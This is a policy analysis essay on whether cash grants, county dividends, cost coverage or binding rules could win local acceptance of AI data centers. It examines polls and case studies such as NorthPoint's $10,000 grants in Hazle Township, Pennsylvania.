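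Lyman's objection can save the plan only if some of those who refused care about the form of the payment as well as its value. That is possible because few people work out present values when they answer a survey, and one large payment may look more like an attempt to buy people off. A yearly check would also go to whoever lives in the county at the time, so a family that bought a house there later would benefit too.

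Paying a dividend annually could also make it less attractive. Unlike a household that receives $10,000 at once, one that expects $4,500 a year has to trust future commissioners to keep paying it. Alaska's legislators have cut the state's dividend despite a large investment fund, and the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation has warned that the account that pays for it could run short. Residents who doubt that payments will last should value them at much less than $90,000. Someone who expects only five checks would value them at about $19,500.

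Lyman's point about education is harder to test. Many residents may well be mistaken about data centers, but the Virginia survey gives little sign that opponents have thought about them less than supporters. Researchers asked people how much five considerations had influenced them, including the local economy, the environment and quality of life. Close to 80% of both opponents and supporters had weighed all five. They could still have had their facts wrong, since a person can worry about water without knowing how much a particular site would use. But Americans heard a great deal about data centers in 2026, and opposition rose throughout the year. Lyman could answer that much of what they heard was misleading, so better information might still help. He would need to show that people who learn more become more willing to accept a data center.

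## The case that payments look like bribes

Shaunna Thomas is executive director of the Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC allied with the Democrats. (A super PAC is a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't donate to candidates.) She thinks residents understand the offer of money and reject it because they distrust the people making it, not because they need more education about data centers. She told Holzman in Heatmap News' *How to Channel Voters’ Anxieties About Data Centers* (2026) that people "don't want to be bribed to accept the acceleration of AI in their lives."

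Her argument is mainly about power. She says voters see a few companies gaining wealth and influence from AI, building its infrastructure without consent, and working closely with the Trump administration. A cash payment changes none of this. Residents who have no say in whether a data center comes may take the money as a sign that someone else has already decided and now wants them to keep quiet.

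Thomas also told Holzman that the public sees slowing data centers as a way to slow AI. People who object for that reason would be taking $10,000 to accept something they think harms everyone, and no local payment could address their objection.

She wants to share the wealth from AI, but only after the government has limited what companies can do and put safety rules in place. She is more sympathetic to a "data dividend", which would pay people, wherever they live, because AI products use their data.

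### The focus groups and the memo

After the midterms, the Guardrails Alliance sent every Democratic office in the House and Senate a memo that it calls a "playbook" for understanding and channeling anxieties about AI and data centers. The memo sets out "key narratives" with sample messages, including one that "AI oligarchs" and their political allies are far out of step with most of the public. Thomas said the group tested several ways of framing the issue and based the narratives on the results. Testing is a sensible way to develop campaign messages, but a message that appeals to voters isn't necessarily the reason they turn down money.

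The group held focus groups in Michigan, Ohio and Iowa in August and September. Thomas said participants were generally open to using AI, but everyone had some concern about how fast companies were developing it. They had little confidence in AI companies or government regulators, though they trusted state regulators more than federal ones. Thomas did not tell Holzman how many people took part, how the group recruited them, what the moderators asked, or how many objected to payments. Without the transcripts, it is unclear whether "bribe" was the participants' own word or her summary.

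The dates are another problem. Thomas said the dividend came up in focus groups because Trump was talking about it, but Trump first used the word on 29 September, two days before the end of the period she gave. Some groups may have met in those two days or in October. Participants may also have been reacting to NorthPoint's offer in Hazle Township, which had been public since June.

Thomas said in the interview that the subject came up because of Trump's remarks. In the comments that Holzman quoted alongside the poll, Thomas said those remarks were why voters said the idea "didn't work for them". Only the second account would mean that Trump's support hurt the idea.

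The group's published polling doesn't settle this. Guardrails Action, an advocacy group that Thomas also directs, and the progressive pollster Data for Progress surveyed more than 3,000 likely voters in the same three states. Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* reports that about 85% were concerned about AI companies and technology executives spending money to influence the midterms. Roughly three-quarters, including about three in five Republicans, said they would be less likely to support a candidate who received money from the industry's super PACs. The article mentions no question about dividends, but it reports that about three-quarters of respondents supported guaranteed jobs for people laid off because of AI, so many voters who distrust the industry still want material help.

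The Guardrails Alliance benefits if Democrats accept its explanation. Two Democratic operatives, Leah Hunt-Hendrix and Thomas, launched it in June with money from technology workers, labor unions and parents, according to *A $5M tech-worker PAC is taking on Big Tech’s $100M war chest* (The Next Web, 2026). Blavity reported that Thomas spoke at the launch of stopping an "autocratic takeover of the Trump administration and the tech sector", so she had connected Trump with the industry's power at least six weeks before the first focus group met. The group also opposes some Democrats. *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026) reported that it would spend $1.2 million against two Republican House candidates and one Democrat, all backed by an AI industry super PAC.

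### Who voters think controls the government

Heatmap's October poll supports part of Thomas's argument. Holzman reported that most voters think AI companies control the government more than oil and gas producers, drug makers, banks or other big industries do. The article doesn't give the percentage or the question's wording. Heatmap might have asked respondents to pick the most powerful industry from a list, or to compare AI companies with each of the others. A majority would be more striking with a list, because it would mean more respondents picked AI companies than all the other industries combined.

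The same poll found that a majority would refuse any payment, but the two majorities may contain quite different people. If each were 52% of the voters polled, as few as 4% could belong to both. If Thomas's explanation is right, people who think AI companies control the government should refuse money more often than other people who dislike data centers just as much. Heatmap has the data to check this, but Holzman's article doesn't report the comparison.

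Other surveys suggest that distrust is one objection among several. In August, survey researchers asked 1,000 American adults about data centers and had opponents explain their objections in their own words. They describe the answers in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*. Concerns about the environment were most common, at 28%, followed by quality of life at 15%, broad distrust of AI and the industry at 13%, and utility costs at 10%. These figures probably understate distrust, because a person who mentions water may also doubt the company's promises about it. Still, they don't suggest that most opponents are mainly concerned with who holds power.

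There is better evidence that rules can change people's answers. In June, the AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters about a data center in their community. With no AI-specific rules, 57% wanted to keep it out and 21% would allow it, according to *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached*. When the institute attached safety rules, opposition fell to 38% and a majority were in favor. The institute campaigns for AI regulation, so it has an interest in this result, and safety rules for AI wouldn't give a town control over its own land. But the change is large, and it came without an offer of money.

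In a focus group run by the center-left think tank Third Way, a slight majority opposed building data centers even if they used no water and didn't raise electricity bills. However, Third Way's *What's in It for Me* describes Americans as curious about possible benefits. That is compatible with Thomas's view, since someone can want a benefit and still resent being offered cash instead of a say.

### Testing the charge of bribery

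In law, a bribe usually goes to someone with a public duty, such as a county commissioner, in return for betraying it. A resident who takes $10,000 and stops objecting hasn't betrayed a public duty. Vote buying is a closer comparison. A vote belongs to the voter, but the law forbids selling it because everyone has to live with the result. When a resident drops an objection to a data center, the neighbors also have to live with the result.

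Thomas's argument isn't set out step by step, but it seems to rest on four premises: the payment depends on consent, it goes to people whose objections matter, it doesn't repair the harm, and the payer already has too much power. How well these premises hold depends on the type of payment. Three examples are a $10,000 grant that a developer gives every nearby household whether or not it objects, compensation for a measured fall in a house's value, and a yearly dividend that a county votes to pay from its taxes.

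A household doesn't have to support the project to get the grant. If the project goes ahead, opponents and supporters get the same check. If one household's objection lowers the chance of that by 0.1 percentage points, objecting costs the household an average of $10 (0.1% of $10,000), which is little reason to stay silent. If the developer instead paid $10,000 for a signed letter of support, refusing to sign would cost the full amount.

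The stakes are much higher for a whole community. If 4,500 households together stopped the project, they would give up $45 million, and some might press their neighbors to drop their objections. A county dividend creates the same pressure, because there is no surplus to share without the data center. Compensation for lost house value is different because it covers a loss that owners would avoid if the project failed, so they have nothing to gain by consenting.

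A payment looks more like a bribe when the recipients are chosen because their objections matter. A developer that offers grants decides who counts as "nearby" and can include the households most likely to sue or to sway a council vote. With compensation, the damage determines who qualifies. The owners who qualify may well be the loudest objectors, but they receive money because they lost something. Renters who hear the same noise get nothing, which is a flaw in the scheme but doesn't make it a bribe.

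The county dividend goes to everyone, including people who live too far away to have much reason to object. In a county of 5,000 households where 100 are close enough to hear the site, the other 4,900 get the same check even though they bear little of the harm, and they can easily outvote the 100. The majority would be selling the minority's peace and quiet, which is a different problem from the county bribing the objectors.

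The most important difference between compensation and a bribe seems to be that full compensation removes one of a person's reasons for objecting. If a $250,000 house would sell for only $230,000 once the data center opens, a $20,000 payment restores what the owner lost. A flat $10,000 grant would cover half of that loss, and a household that lost nothing would come out $10,000 ahead. Neither the grant nor the dividend makes the site quieter, so a resident who objected to the noise still has the same reason to object, plus a financial reason not to.

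**Is the payer already too powerful?** A developer offering grants chooses the amount, the boundary of the eligible area and the date. It has less control over compensation if an independent appraiser measures the loss. The county dividend does best on this question because residents can vote out the commissioners who set it. Residents may still distrust commissioners who negotiated with the developer under a confidentiality agreement. A county that has promised every household a check may also hesitate to fine the company whose taxes pay for it.

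A company's power affects how freely people can refuse its money. Power alone doesn't make a payment a bribe, since a powerful company that pays for damage it caused is doing what it should. But in the University of Virginia survey, poorer non-supporters asked for less money than richer ones. A company offering the same sum everywhere would therefore win consent most easily from poorer people, because they can least afford to refuse.

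### Compensation as ordinary fairness

Defenders of payments can reply that people who bear a burden for others should be compensated. Governments pay owners whose land they take for a road, and many employers pay extra for night shifts. Debbie Jennings defended NorthPoint's grants as compensation on similar grounds. And if the county approves the project anyway, neighbors who turned down the money still have to live with the noise, while the developer keeps what it would have paid them.

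This reply is strongest where residents can't stop the project. The developer then has little reason to buy their consent, and a payment at least reduces what they lose. The reply is much weaker where residents can block the project, because they can then avoid the loss altogether.

Most communities are somewhere in between, with no formal veto but some ability to sue or to vote out the council. Suppose a data center would cost each household $20,000 in noise and lost house value, and has a 90% chance of approval if nobody fights it. The developer offers $10,000 per household, but only if the community drops its opposition:

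expected loss if residents accept = 0.9 × ($20,000 − $10,000) = $9,000

expected loss if they fight = *p* × $20,000

Here *p* is the chance that the project is approved if residents fight it. They do better by accepting the offer if *p* is above 45% and by fighting if it is below. Such an offer puts pressure on people partly because they expect to lose, which is close to what Thomas objects to. If the grant came without that condition, residents could fight the project and still collect the money if they lost.

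Thomas could accept much of the fairness argument, since she says payments must come with policies that put the technology under democratic control before companies deploy it. Her order of steps is harder to defend for people who live near a site where construction starts next spring. Congress may take years to pass AI safety rules, and until then these residents would live with the project's effects without compensation. A local vote on the project, or a seat in the negotiations, would give them a say much sooner.

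### Payments that escape the charge

Payments look least like bribes when they compensate for a measured loss, especially if the law requires them of every developer and an independent appraiser sets the amount. A company that covers the electricity costs it creates is also preventing a loss to its neighbors instead of paying them to accept one. Chalfant (2026) reported in *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds* that commitments to pay these costs and reduce local environmental harm could soften support for statewide moratoriums.

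A county dividend could also avoid looking like a bribe if residents first approve the project in a binding vote and the households closest to the site receive more than the rest. A flat grant from a developer is harder to defend. It would most clearly avoid looking like a bribe if the law required it, because the developer would then owe the money regardless of how residents responded. A payment in return for a signature or a promise of silence does look like a bribe.

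Residents may not draw these distinctions. Some in Hazle Township compared NorthPoint's grants to a bribe even though the company wasn't asking for their support. Thomas also thinks people will view a payment differently if the president or a big AI company endorses it. A pollster could test her broader explanation by offering two randomly chosen groups the same sum for the same data center and telling only one group that residents would hold a binding vote on the project. If Thomas is right, more people in that group should accept the money.

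## The case for covering costs and limiting harm instead of paying cash

Some advocates think developers should deal with the harm a data center causes before offering anyone money. They believe residents are turning down a bad deal, in which neighbors pay more for electricity and live with the noise while others collect the profits. In their view, a better deal would have the developer pay for the power and grid equipment its site needs, help lower household bills, and accept enforceable limits on water use and noise.

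Kristin Eberhard, vice president of policy at Rewiring America, a nonprofit that promotes home energy upgrades, made this argument in Boise State Public Radio's *A new study shows public opposition to data centers could change* (2026). She said much of the concern is "opposition to a bad bargain", not a reflex against growth. In *Voters are skeptical of data centers, but they support Homegrown Energy* (2026), Rewiring America calls paying the full cost of infrastructure "only the floor" and says data centers should also fund rooftop solar, batteries, heat pumps and insulation in local homes. These upgrades would lower household bills and leave the grid with more power to spare when demand peaks.

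Other supporters of this approach put more weight on negotiation. Brookings' *Why community benefit agreements are necessary for data centers* (2026) recommends that AI companies negotiate these agreements with local leaders. *A Question of Fit* (Kassir, 2026), a report from a Caltech policy center, argues for settling binding terms early, because a community loses most of its leverage once a project has its approvals and the utility has agreed to serve it. Before then, the community may have more leverage than it realizes, since a faster grid connection can be worth more to a developer than a tax break.

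### Which costs a developer can cover

A data center can raise other customers' bills in two ways. The utility may build substations, power lines and generation for the site and recover some of the cost from everyone else. The site's demand can also make electricity more expensive. Kassir thinks equipment costs are much easier to assign to the developer than higher electricity prices. A utility can charge very large customers a special rate, called a large-load tariff, and make them pay a minimum amount whether or not they use the power.

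The minimum payment matters because a data center might close early. Suppose a utility spends $300 million on equipment for one site and plans to recover it evenly over 20 years. If the site closes after five years, the utility still has $225 million to recover, ignoring interest. Unless the company has already committed to pay that amount, spreading it over 500,000 households would cost each one $450.

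A developer can't easily promise that bills won't rise. Prices depend on fuel, transmission limits and market rules as well as on the new site, and Kassir finds no general rule for how data centers affect electricity rates. The company can reduce the risk by storing power in batteries or using less when the grid is under strain, but residents whose bills go up anyway may still blame the data center.

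Limits on water and noise also need careful wording. A data center can stay under a yearly cap on water use and still use a lot in the driest months, so Kassir suggests looking at peak demand and requiring cuts during droughts. To limit noise and fumes, a locality could restrict backup generators to real emergencies and necessary testing, then monitor how often they run. These limits help the closest households most, whereas NorthPoint's grants would pay every eligible household in Hazle Township the same amount.

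### What the surveys asked

*Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026), from the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication and George Mason University, found that 74% of registered voters supported requiring new data centers to make up for the power they use by fitting local homes with solar panels and weatherizing them (mainly insulation and sealing drafts). Even among conservative Republicans, 63% supported the requirement. The researchers interviewed 930 registered voters between 17 and 26 April, with a margin of error of 3 points. Boise State Public Radio reported that 74% of respondents would be more supportive of data centers if developers helped offset their home electricity costs, but the survey didn't ask that.

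In the same survey, 58% opposed a data center in their local area and only 15% supported one. Since 58% and 74% add up to 132%, at least 32% of voters must have both opposed a local data center and supported the requirement. Those views are consistent, because someone who doesn't want a data center can still think that any company building one should pay for solar panels.

The requirement would also be hard to meet in a rural county. If a data center uses as much electricity as 100,000 homes and the county has 5,000 homes, upgrades that cut every home's use of grid power to zero would offset only 5% of the data center's use. The developer would have to pay for work on homes far away or install many more panels than the local households need. Voters answering the Yale question were not asked to weigh this difficulty.

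The Rainey Center, a policy group that favors building data centers, surveyed 1,010 registered voters through an online panel between 15 and 18 May, with a margin of error of 3.3 points. Rainey Center's *Data Centers* (2026) reports that 66% supported requiring operators to sign a community benefits agreement before construction, including 35% who strongly supported it. The question described an agreement covering local hiring, infrastructure upgrades and "payments to the community". Because the package included money, the result can't show that voters prefer other benefits to money. Among the same voters, 29% had a favorable view of data centers and 48% had an unfavorable one.

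Between 17 and 19 July, Morning Consult asked 2,202 registered voters to choose among three statements about data centers. The poll had a margin of error of 2 points and was conducted for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. According to the group's *Data Center National Polling* (2026), 42% said data centers bring benefits but should follow stronger rules protecting residents. Another 29% wanted communities to limit construction because the costs outweigh the benefits, and 14% wanted communities to support it. This suggests that many people would rather have rules than a ban, but the question was about data centers in general, not one near the respondent's home.

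In the October poll that Chalfant reported, commitments on costs and environmental harm softened support for statewide moratoriums. But the poll also doesn't show whether those commitments would reduce opposition to local projects, since a voter who no longer supports a statewide moratorium may still fight a project a mile away.

### Why these results look so unlike Heatmap's

Heatmap asked people to accept a data center near them in exchange for money and let them answer that no amount would be enough. The Yale and Rainey questions asked whether companies should have to provide a benefit, so respondents could say yes without agreeing to live near a data center. The dates probably matter too, because Yale and Rainey did their interviews in spring, and opposition grew over the summer.

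The AI Policy Institute's June poll shows how much results can depend on the answers offered. With AI safety rules attached, 47% of voters would allow a local data center. But when the institute made voters choose between a data center with those rules and one without any, 74% chose the one with rules and 6% the one without. So at least 27% of voters preferred the regulated data center to the unregulated one but didn't say they would allow it.

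Questions about becoming "more supportive" cause a similar problem, because a person can become much more supportive and still be opposed. Suppose 100 residents rate a proposed data center from 0 to 10, where 4 or less means opposed, 5 means undecided and 6 or more means in favor. Initially, 58 are opposed, 27 undecided and 15 in favor, the same split as in the Yale survey. The developer then promises to cover its grid costs, and everyone who likes the promise raises their rating by two points.

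| Rating before the promise | Residents | Number who raise their rating | Position afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 40 | 52 oppose |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 support, 2 oppose |
| 5 | 27 | 20 | 20 support, 7 undecided |
| 8 | 15 | 10 | 15 support |

The promise makes 74 residents more supportive, but 54 still oppose the project, only four fewer than before. The promise still helps, since support rises from 15 to 39 and a neighbor who has moved from 1 to 3 may be less likely to sue. But a headline that 74% are "more supportive" would be very misleading about how a local vote would go.

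The Rainey Center's own summary makes this mistake easy to make. The Center told voters that many modern data centers reuse the same cooling water for up to ten years, then reported that support swung by "a net +31 points". That figure is the 37% who called themselves more supportive minus the 6% who called themselves less supportive. Some of the 37% must already have liked data centers, and others may have moved only from strong to mild opposition, so the share of supporters could have risen by far less than 31 points.

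People may also overstate how much a fact or promise affects them when a pollster asks directly. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) describes an OpenAI-funded experiment that the polling firm TrueDot ran in October. TrueDot asked half its sample how much candidates' positions on data centers influenced their vote, and 57% answered "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had any influence at all, and only 33% said they did. The Rainey Center offered "no change in my view" as an answer, but first asking a separate yes-or-no question about whether views had changed might well have produced smaller shifts.

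Respondents also had to assume that companies would keep their promises. The Rainey Center described Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge as "requiring" technology companies to generate their own electricity, and asked whether knowing this changed voters' views. It told respondents later in the survey that the pledge was voluntary and had no legal enforcement, after many had already answered questions as if companies had no choice.

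Some sponsors also wanted a particular answer. Russ Walker, the Rainey Center's vice president of policy, wrote in an opinion article for the Arizona Daily Star that the opposition is "rooted in ignorance" and that measures such as community benefits agreements "turn skeptics into supporters". The center reported poll results for eight arguments in favor of data centers and none against. Rewiring America, which collaborated on the Yale report according to Boise State Public Radio, campaigns for the home upgrades that the survey question described. The Yale and George Mason researchers published the result accurately, but the radio story presented support for a requirement as support for data centers.

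### Whether lower bills would be enough

E&E News' *What do people know about data centers* describes a poll in which support for a local data center halved if it would add $10 to monthly energy bills. At $25, 48% of the people who had been open to a project said they would oppose it. These answers suggest that a developer who covers those added costs can avoid losing people who might otherwise accept the project. They don't show that it would win over people who were already opposed, who may have objected for other reasons.

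Polls differ on how much electricity bills matter compared with other complaints. In TrueDot's survey of 1,952 registered voters, higher bills were the most common worry, at 23%, followed by harm from AI and strain on the grid at 15% each, and water use at 13%. But when researchers asked opponents of data centers in August to explain their views in their own words, only 10% singled out utility costs, Talking Points Memo reported. People may worry about bills when they see them on a list but think first of water or noise when asked an open-ended question.

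A Harvard survey also suggests that cheaper electricity alone wouldn't be enough. YouGov interviewed 1,000 Americans for it in November 2025, and 40% supported a data center in their area while 32% opposed one. About two-thirds expected local electricity prices to rise, but views about quality of life were twice as important as electricity prices in explaining support, according to Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026). This is a reason to limit noise and pollution, which affect daily life more directly than a bill credit does.

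Covering costs may still have to come before any other financial offer. Kassir cites survey research in which telling people about possible property tax savings did little to raise support until researchers also told them that electricity rates had not risen. This weakens the case for a county dividend on its own, because residents who expect higher bills may see the check as their own money coming back.

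The success of this approach may depend on whether people are judging the building or the AI industry. Stephen Ansolabehere, who designed the Harvard survey, said in the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* that Americans judge data centers as they do other big industrial projects, by weighing benefits and burdens. If so, quieter equipment and lower bills should help. However, the National Security Institute at the University of Virginia concluded in 2026 that people weigh the pros and cons of other facilities but judge the whole AI industry when they consider a data center. Its randomized experiment compared data centers with warehouses, nuclear power plants and landfills.

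Both may be right about the time of their research. The Harvard survey came before most of the fall in support, and public feeling about AI companies may have become a larger factor since then. If so, a developer that keeps its generators quiet and pays for every substation can still face neighbors who object to what the servers do.

### Promises, rules and enforcement

Shaunna Thomas's objection to cash payments, that residents doubt the people offering them, also largely applies to a company's promise to keep bills down. The promise may even be harder to believe, because a household can check whether $10,000 has arrived but can't see who paid for a power line. Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (March 2026) found that only 26% of people trusted big technology companies on data centers.

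Supporters of binding rules reply that residents don't need to trust a company if the law requires it to act. Voters seem to distinguish between binding rules and voluntary pledges. After the Rainey Center told respondents that the Ratepayer Protection Pledge was voluntary, 61% wanted Congress to turn it into law and only 15% thought the pledge was enough. Blue Rose Research found that 72% trusted government agencies such as the Environmental Protection Agency on data centers, and 66% trusted their governor.

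However, a rule moves the question of trust from the company to whoever enforces it. People in Thomas's focus groups had little confidence in government regulators, which fits poorly with the 72%. They may like the idea of an environmental agency more than they trust it to take on a rich company. The penalty also has to be large enough. A company that cares only about money will obey a limit if

*q* × *F* > *G*

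where *q* is the chance that inspectors catch a violation, *F* is the fine and *G* is what the company saves by breaking the limit. If ignoring a water limit saves $2 million a year and inspectors catch half of all violations, the fine must be more than $4 million. A smaller fine just becomes part of the cost of running the site.

Some states have gone beyond voluntary promises. Minnesota charges data centers annual fees that help pay for energy upgrades in low-income homes, according to Rewiring America. McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026) reported that Pennsylvania has adopted what its governor called the "strictest guardrails in the nation". The federal law that Trump signed on 3 December also replaces promises about electricity costs with a legal duty. Opposition should start to fall as voters learn about the law if their main objection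 is a bad bargain on electricity, but it should change very little if they mostly object to noise, water use or AI itself.

A locality can also ask a developer to post a bond up front, which the developer loses if it breaks its commitments. Residents then don't have to rely on the developer's good intentions or wait for a court to collect a fine. On 3 November, voters in Perry, Ohio, approved a measure that requires very large data centers to post a bond before they can seek a tax break. Lundry reports that it passed with 87% of the vote, a higher share than the average for outright bans elsewhere. The result shows that conditions are popular, but people who want no data center also had good reason to vote for the bond.

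## What happened where developers or counties offered money

Surveys record how people think they would respond to a hypothetical data center. Developers and counties have also made real offers of money, and some of those projects have since been approved or rejected. These decisions can show whether money helped get a project built. They are weaker evidence of whether residents accepted the project, because officials and judges made most of them.

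### Hazle Township's $10,000 grants

In November 2025, Hazle Township's supervisors voted 3-0 to deny NorthPoint's plans for 15 buildings, according to WVIA's *Residents raise questions as developer describes Hazle Twp. data center plans* (2026). Food & Water Watch, which campaigns against data centers, reported in *Hazle Township, PA Unanimously Rejects Data Center Campus* (2025) that more than 200 residents attended. NorthPoint did not offer anyone $10,000 until seven months after the vote.

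NorthPoint challenged the decision in court and kept applying for state permits. In May 2026 it announced a $30 million fund, partly to offset short-term increases in residents' utility bills, The Sunday Dispatch reported. Around the end of that month, a county judge ruled against the company. The judge said the project had to go through the "special exception" process, in which a zoning board holds a hearing on the individual proposal, according to Audacy's *Hazle Township pauses data center approvals to rewrite zoning rules*. On 8 June the supervisors suspended parts of the zoning ordinance for 180 days, which stopped new data center applications. NorthPoint announced the household grants 16 days later.

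The township's denial, the court ruling and the moratorium all came before the cash offer, so none of them was a response to it. Infocom seems to be mistaken in reporting that residents rejected the project in October despite the money. Its report may be based on a meeting late that month where dozens of people commented on draft zoning rules.

Press accounts also differ on who would be paid. Infocom describes a payment to every resident, as do Lieberman and Dalton in a video for the media outlet More Perfect Union. But NorthPoint's figures fit only one payment per household, because the grant fund is $45 million and the township has about 4,500 households. At an average of 2.3 people per household, paying every resident would cost about $104 million.

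NorthPoint will pay the grants only if the project wins approval and the first building gets its certificate of occupancy, which allows people to start using it. PhillyVoice described the grants as having "no strings attached", which is accurate in that households can spend the money as they like and don't have to support the project. TechSpot's *A developer offered every household in a Pennsylvania town $10,000* (2026) instead ties the money to approval of the first building, but the occupancy condition is more reliable because it comes from NorthPoint's announcement. That condition also makes the grant less certain, since a developer can win approval and never build.

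Besides cash, NorthPoint promised to pay for any transmission upgrades, cool the servers with reclaimed wastewater, and keep noise at the property line no louder than a household dishwasher. This makes Hazle a partial test of covering costs and limiting harm as well, and those promises don't seem to have won over the project's opponents either. Supporters of that approach could reply that they want rules a locality writes and enforces, not promises from a developer that is suing the township.

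NorthPoint may also have made its offer to help secure a state tax exemption. Pennsylvania exempts qualifying data centers from a 6% sales tax on computer equipment, and in August the governor tied that exemption to new standards. Developers who want it must "have the support of the local community", his spokesperson said, according to IBTimes UK's *Pennsylvania AI Data Centre Firm Offers Eligible Households $10,000 if Project Opens*. The exemption would save $300 million on $5 billion of equipment, so a $165 million package could make financial sense even if it did little more than help a project qualify.

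### Who in Hazle would take the money

The median household income in Hazle is about $60,000, so the $10,000 grant is worth about two months' income. The Wall Street Journal still found few residents eager to have the data center for the payout, according to Tom's Hardware's *Data center developer offers $10,000 checks to 4,500 households*. Jeff Fasnacht, a retired teacher who lives near the site, told the Journal that the data center would cost him more than $10,000 in property value. The grant would cover a 5% fall in the value of a $200,000 house.

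One critic on an opposition group's Facebook page called the package "bribery", the same charge Thomas makes against such payments in general. Ed Parks, who lives in a resort community next to the site, said NorthPoint was trying to "drive a wedge" between people like him and residents a couple of miles away, TechSpot reported. The flat grant gives both groups the same amount, although Parks would hear much more of the noise.

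Other residents doubted the promises or thought their answer made no difference. Annmarie Parks told Lieberman she would love someone to hand her $10,000 but didn't believe it would happen. Another said the developers would push the project through whether or not people took the money. A larger payment wouldn't solve either problem.

Some people would accept the money. One resident, asked in Spanish about the $10,000, answered "of course" and said it would be good to see progress. Greg Judd, who runs an electrical construction company in Hazleton, came to the October zoning meeting with about a dozen employees to support the draft rules. He said data center development had helped his business, so he may support the rules more because of contracts than because of the grant.

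These interviews can't show what share of the township would take the money. Heatmap's national poll implies that roughly a quarter of voters would accept $10,000. If the same share of Hazle's households did, more than 1,100 would take the money, but a reporter who talked to a few dozen people could still hear mostly refusals.

NorthPoint has appealed to the Commonwealth Court, a state appeals court, and the township has until 7 December to adopt new zoning rules, according to Times Leader's *Hazle Twp. residents debate proposed data center ordinance*. PhillyVoice says the moratorium ends in January, but 180 days from 8 June is Saturday, 5 December, which fits a deadline on the following Monday.

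The township's draft rules would permit data centers in an industrial district without a special exception hearing and reduce the required setback from 1,250 feet to 500. The county's model ordinance recommends at least 2,000 feet from homes. NorthPoint says its closest building would be more than 1,500 feet from the nearest house, so the company might have to redesign the campus under the county's standard but probably not under the township's draft.

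Hazle could still end up allowing the project it rejected, but the grants might not be the reason. The supervisors had started rewriting the rules before NorthPoint announced the grants, and Pennsylvania municipalities generally have to allow every lawful land use somewhere within their borders.

### De Soto and Frederick County

In De Soto, Digital Realty's credits of about $1,000 a year for ten years are worth about $7,700 today at 5% interest. A credit on a utility bill can help renters directly, while a property tax credit goes to owners.

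The company bought about 1,435 acres in the city in May 2026 and showed the council preliminary plans on 4 June, but had not submitted formal plans at that point. The first phase would have nine buildings and need 600 megawatts, according to Lawrence Journal-World's *A second major data center project has been proposed in De Soto*. In the petition *NO MORE DATA CENTERS IN DE SOTO KS*, opponents ask the city to stop all talks and impose a two-year moratorium. In June, the councils of nearby Gardner and Edgerton refused to adopt six-month pauses, according to Johnson County Post's *De Soto could get a second data center* (2026).

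The credits are still a proposal, so De Soto isn't yet evidence for or against household payments. Even an approval would be hard to interpret, because the city council approved a different company's 1.14-million-square-foot data center in August 2025 (Ingram's, *De Soto City Council Approves 1.14M Square Foot Data Center*, 2025), before Digital Realty offered anyone a credit.

Frederick County's $110 million agreement with Catellus failed much faster. The county announced it on 1 September, and it was rejected on 14 September. Its largest items were a community center and a school renovation, the kind of public project Maryland's energy office had encouraged when it told counties to make "wish lists" for data center developers (Hoplamazian, 2026, *Want an animal shelter?*). Neither would make a data center quieter or reduce its demand for power. The $110 million wasn't enough to save the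 deal, but people could have objected to the terms, the data center itself, or the idea of accepting one in exchange for a community center.

### Projects that advanced after a deal

On 17 November, the borough council in Olyphant, Pennsylvania, voted 5-2 for a $101 million agreement with the developer ERCOR Triboro, over the objections of the residents who came to speak, according to WVIA's *Olyphant Council sides with data center developer over pleas from residents* (2026). The community payment is larger than Frederick County's largest items combined. The borough is due to receive $75 million of it in yearly payments of $5 million, starting after it issues a permit for the site's substation. The rest is for community investment, emergency services, infrastructure and parks.

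The same vote settled a lawsuit that ERCOR had filed in June to avoid a hearing where residents and council members could have cross-examined its experts. ERCOR argued that the zoning already allowed a data center on land where the borough had approved warehouses. The borough's lawyer said the settlement made the company comply with local conditions, whereas a loss in court could have meant no restrictions. The five members who voted yes didn't explain their votes, so fear of losing in court may have mattered as much as the money.

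Residents at the meeting still opposed the project. One called the deal "a council benefits agreement", and another was collecting signatures calling for council members to resign. Many complained that the deal left out the school district, whose campus is 1.5 miles from the site. The project still needs final land development approval.

Something similar happened in Saline Township, Michigan. Its leaders voted to block a $43 billion data center for OpenAI's Stargate project, and the developer sued. The township settled in return for a few million dollars for emergency services, farmland preservation and other local needs. The companies later gave $10 million for a recreation center in the neighboring city of Saline. The city's mayor, Brian Marl, told Hoplamazian he didn't think the gift was "game-changing locally" in how people felt about the data center. Construction is under way, and he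 still hears from residents who want to stop it.

Neither place supports Trump's claim that financial deals turn very unpopular data centers into very popular ones. The only example he named was the disputed one in Louisiana. He may have meant the $50,000 bonuses that Hoplamazian reports Meta gave to teachers in Richland Parish, but bonuses for teachers don't show what the neighbors thought.

At a rally, Trump told communities to ask for $10,000, $15,000 or $20,000 per resident and said developers would pay. In Hazle, $20,000 per resident would cost about $200 million, more than NorthPoint's whole package.

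Salem Township, in the same Pennsylvania county as Hazle, is a better example for advocates of payments. In the autumn its supervisors voted 2-0 to expand the area zoned for data centers, at a packed meeting where most speakers supported the change. Willis reported in *Salem Township (and Especially Its Landowners) Welcome More Data Center* that 194 landowners stood to share $1.4 billion from selling their land, an average of about $7.2 million per family. A separate $43 million community package included $12 million for a small hospital with an emergency department, in an area that lost its emergency room in 2022. Willis writes for a natural gas publication and openly celebrated the result.

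The Salem sellers would get about 700 times what a Hazle household would, and they would move away, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence of what people would accept to live beside a data center. A few hundred people with that much at stake can also fill a meeting. Other residents sued over access to earlier meetings, and a judge ordered the planning commission to vote again. Teri Barren, a Salem resident, told Lieberman she had nothing against AI but thought 56 data centers in one township were "absurd".

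Lancaster, Pennsylvania, made a deal closer to what supporters of binding rules want. It requires the developers to use only clean energy, hire locally, report every year and pay $20 million into community development funds, Hoplamazian reported. Its terms are a model for other agreements, but it isn't yet clear whether the deal changed residents' minds.

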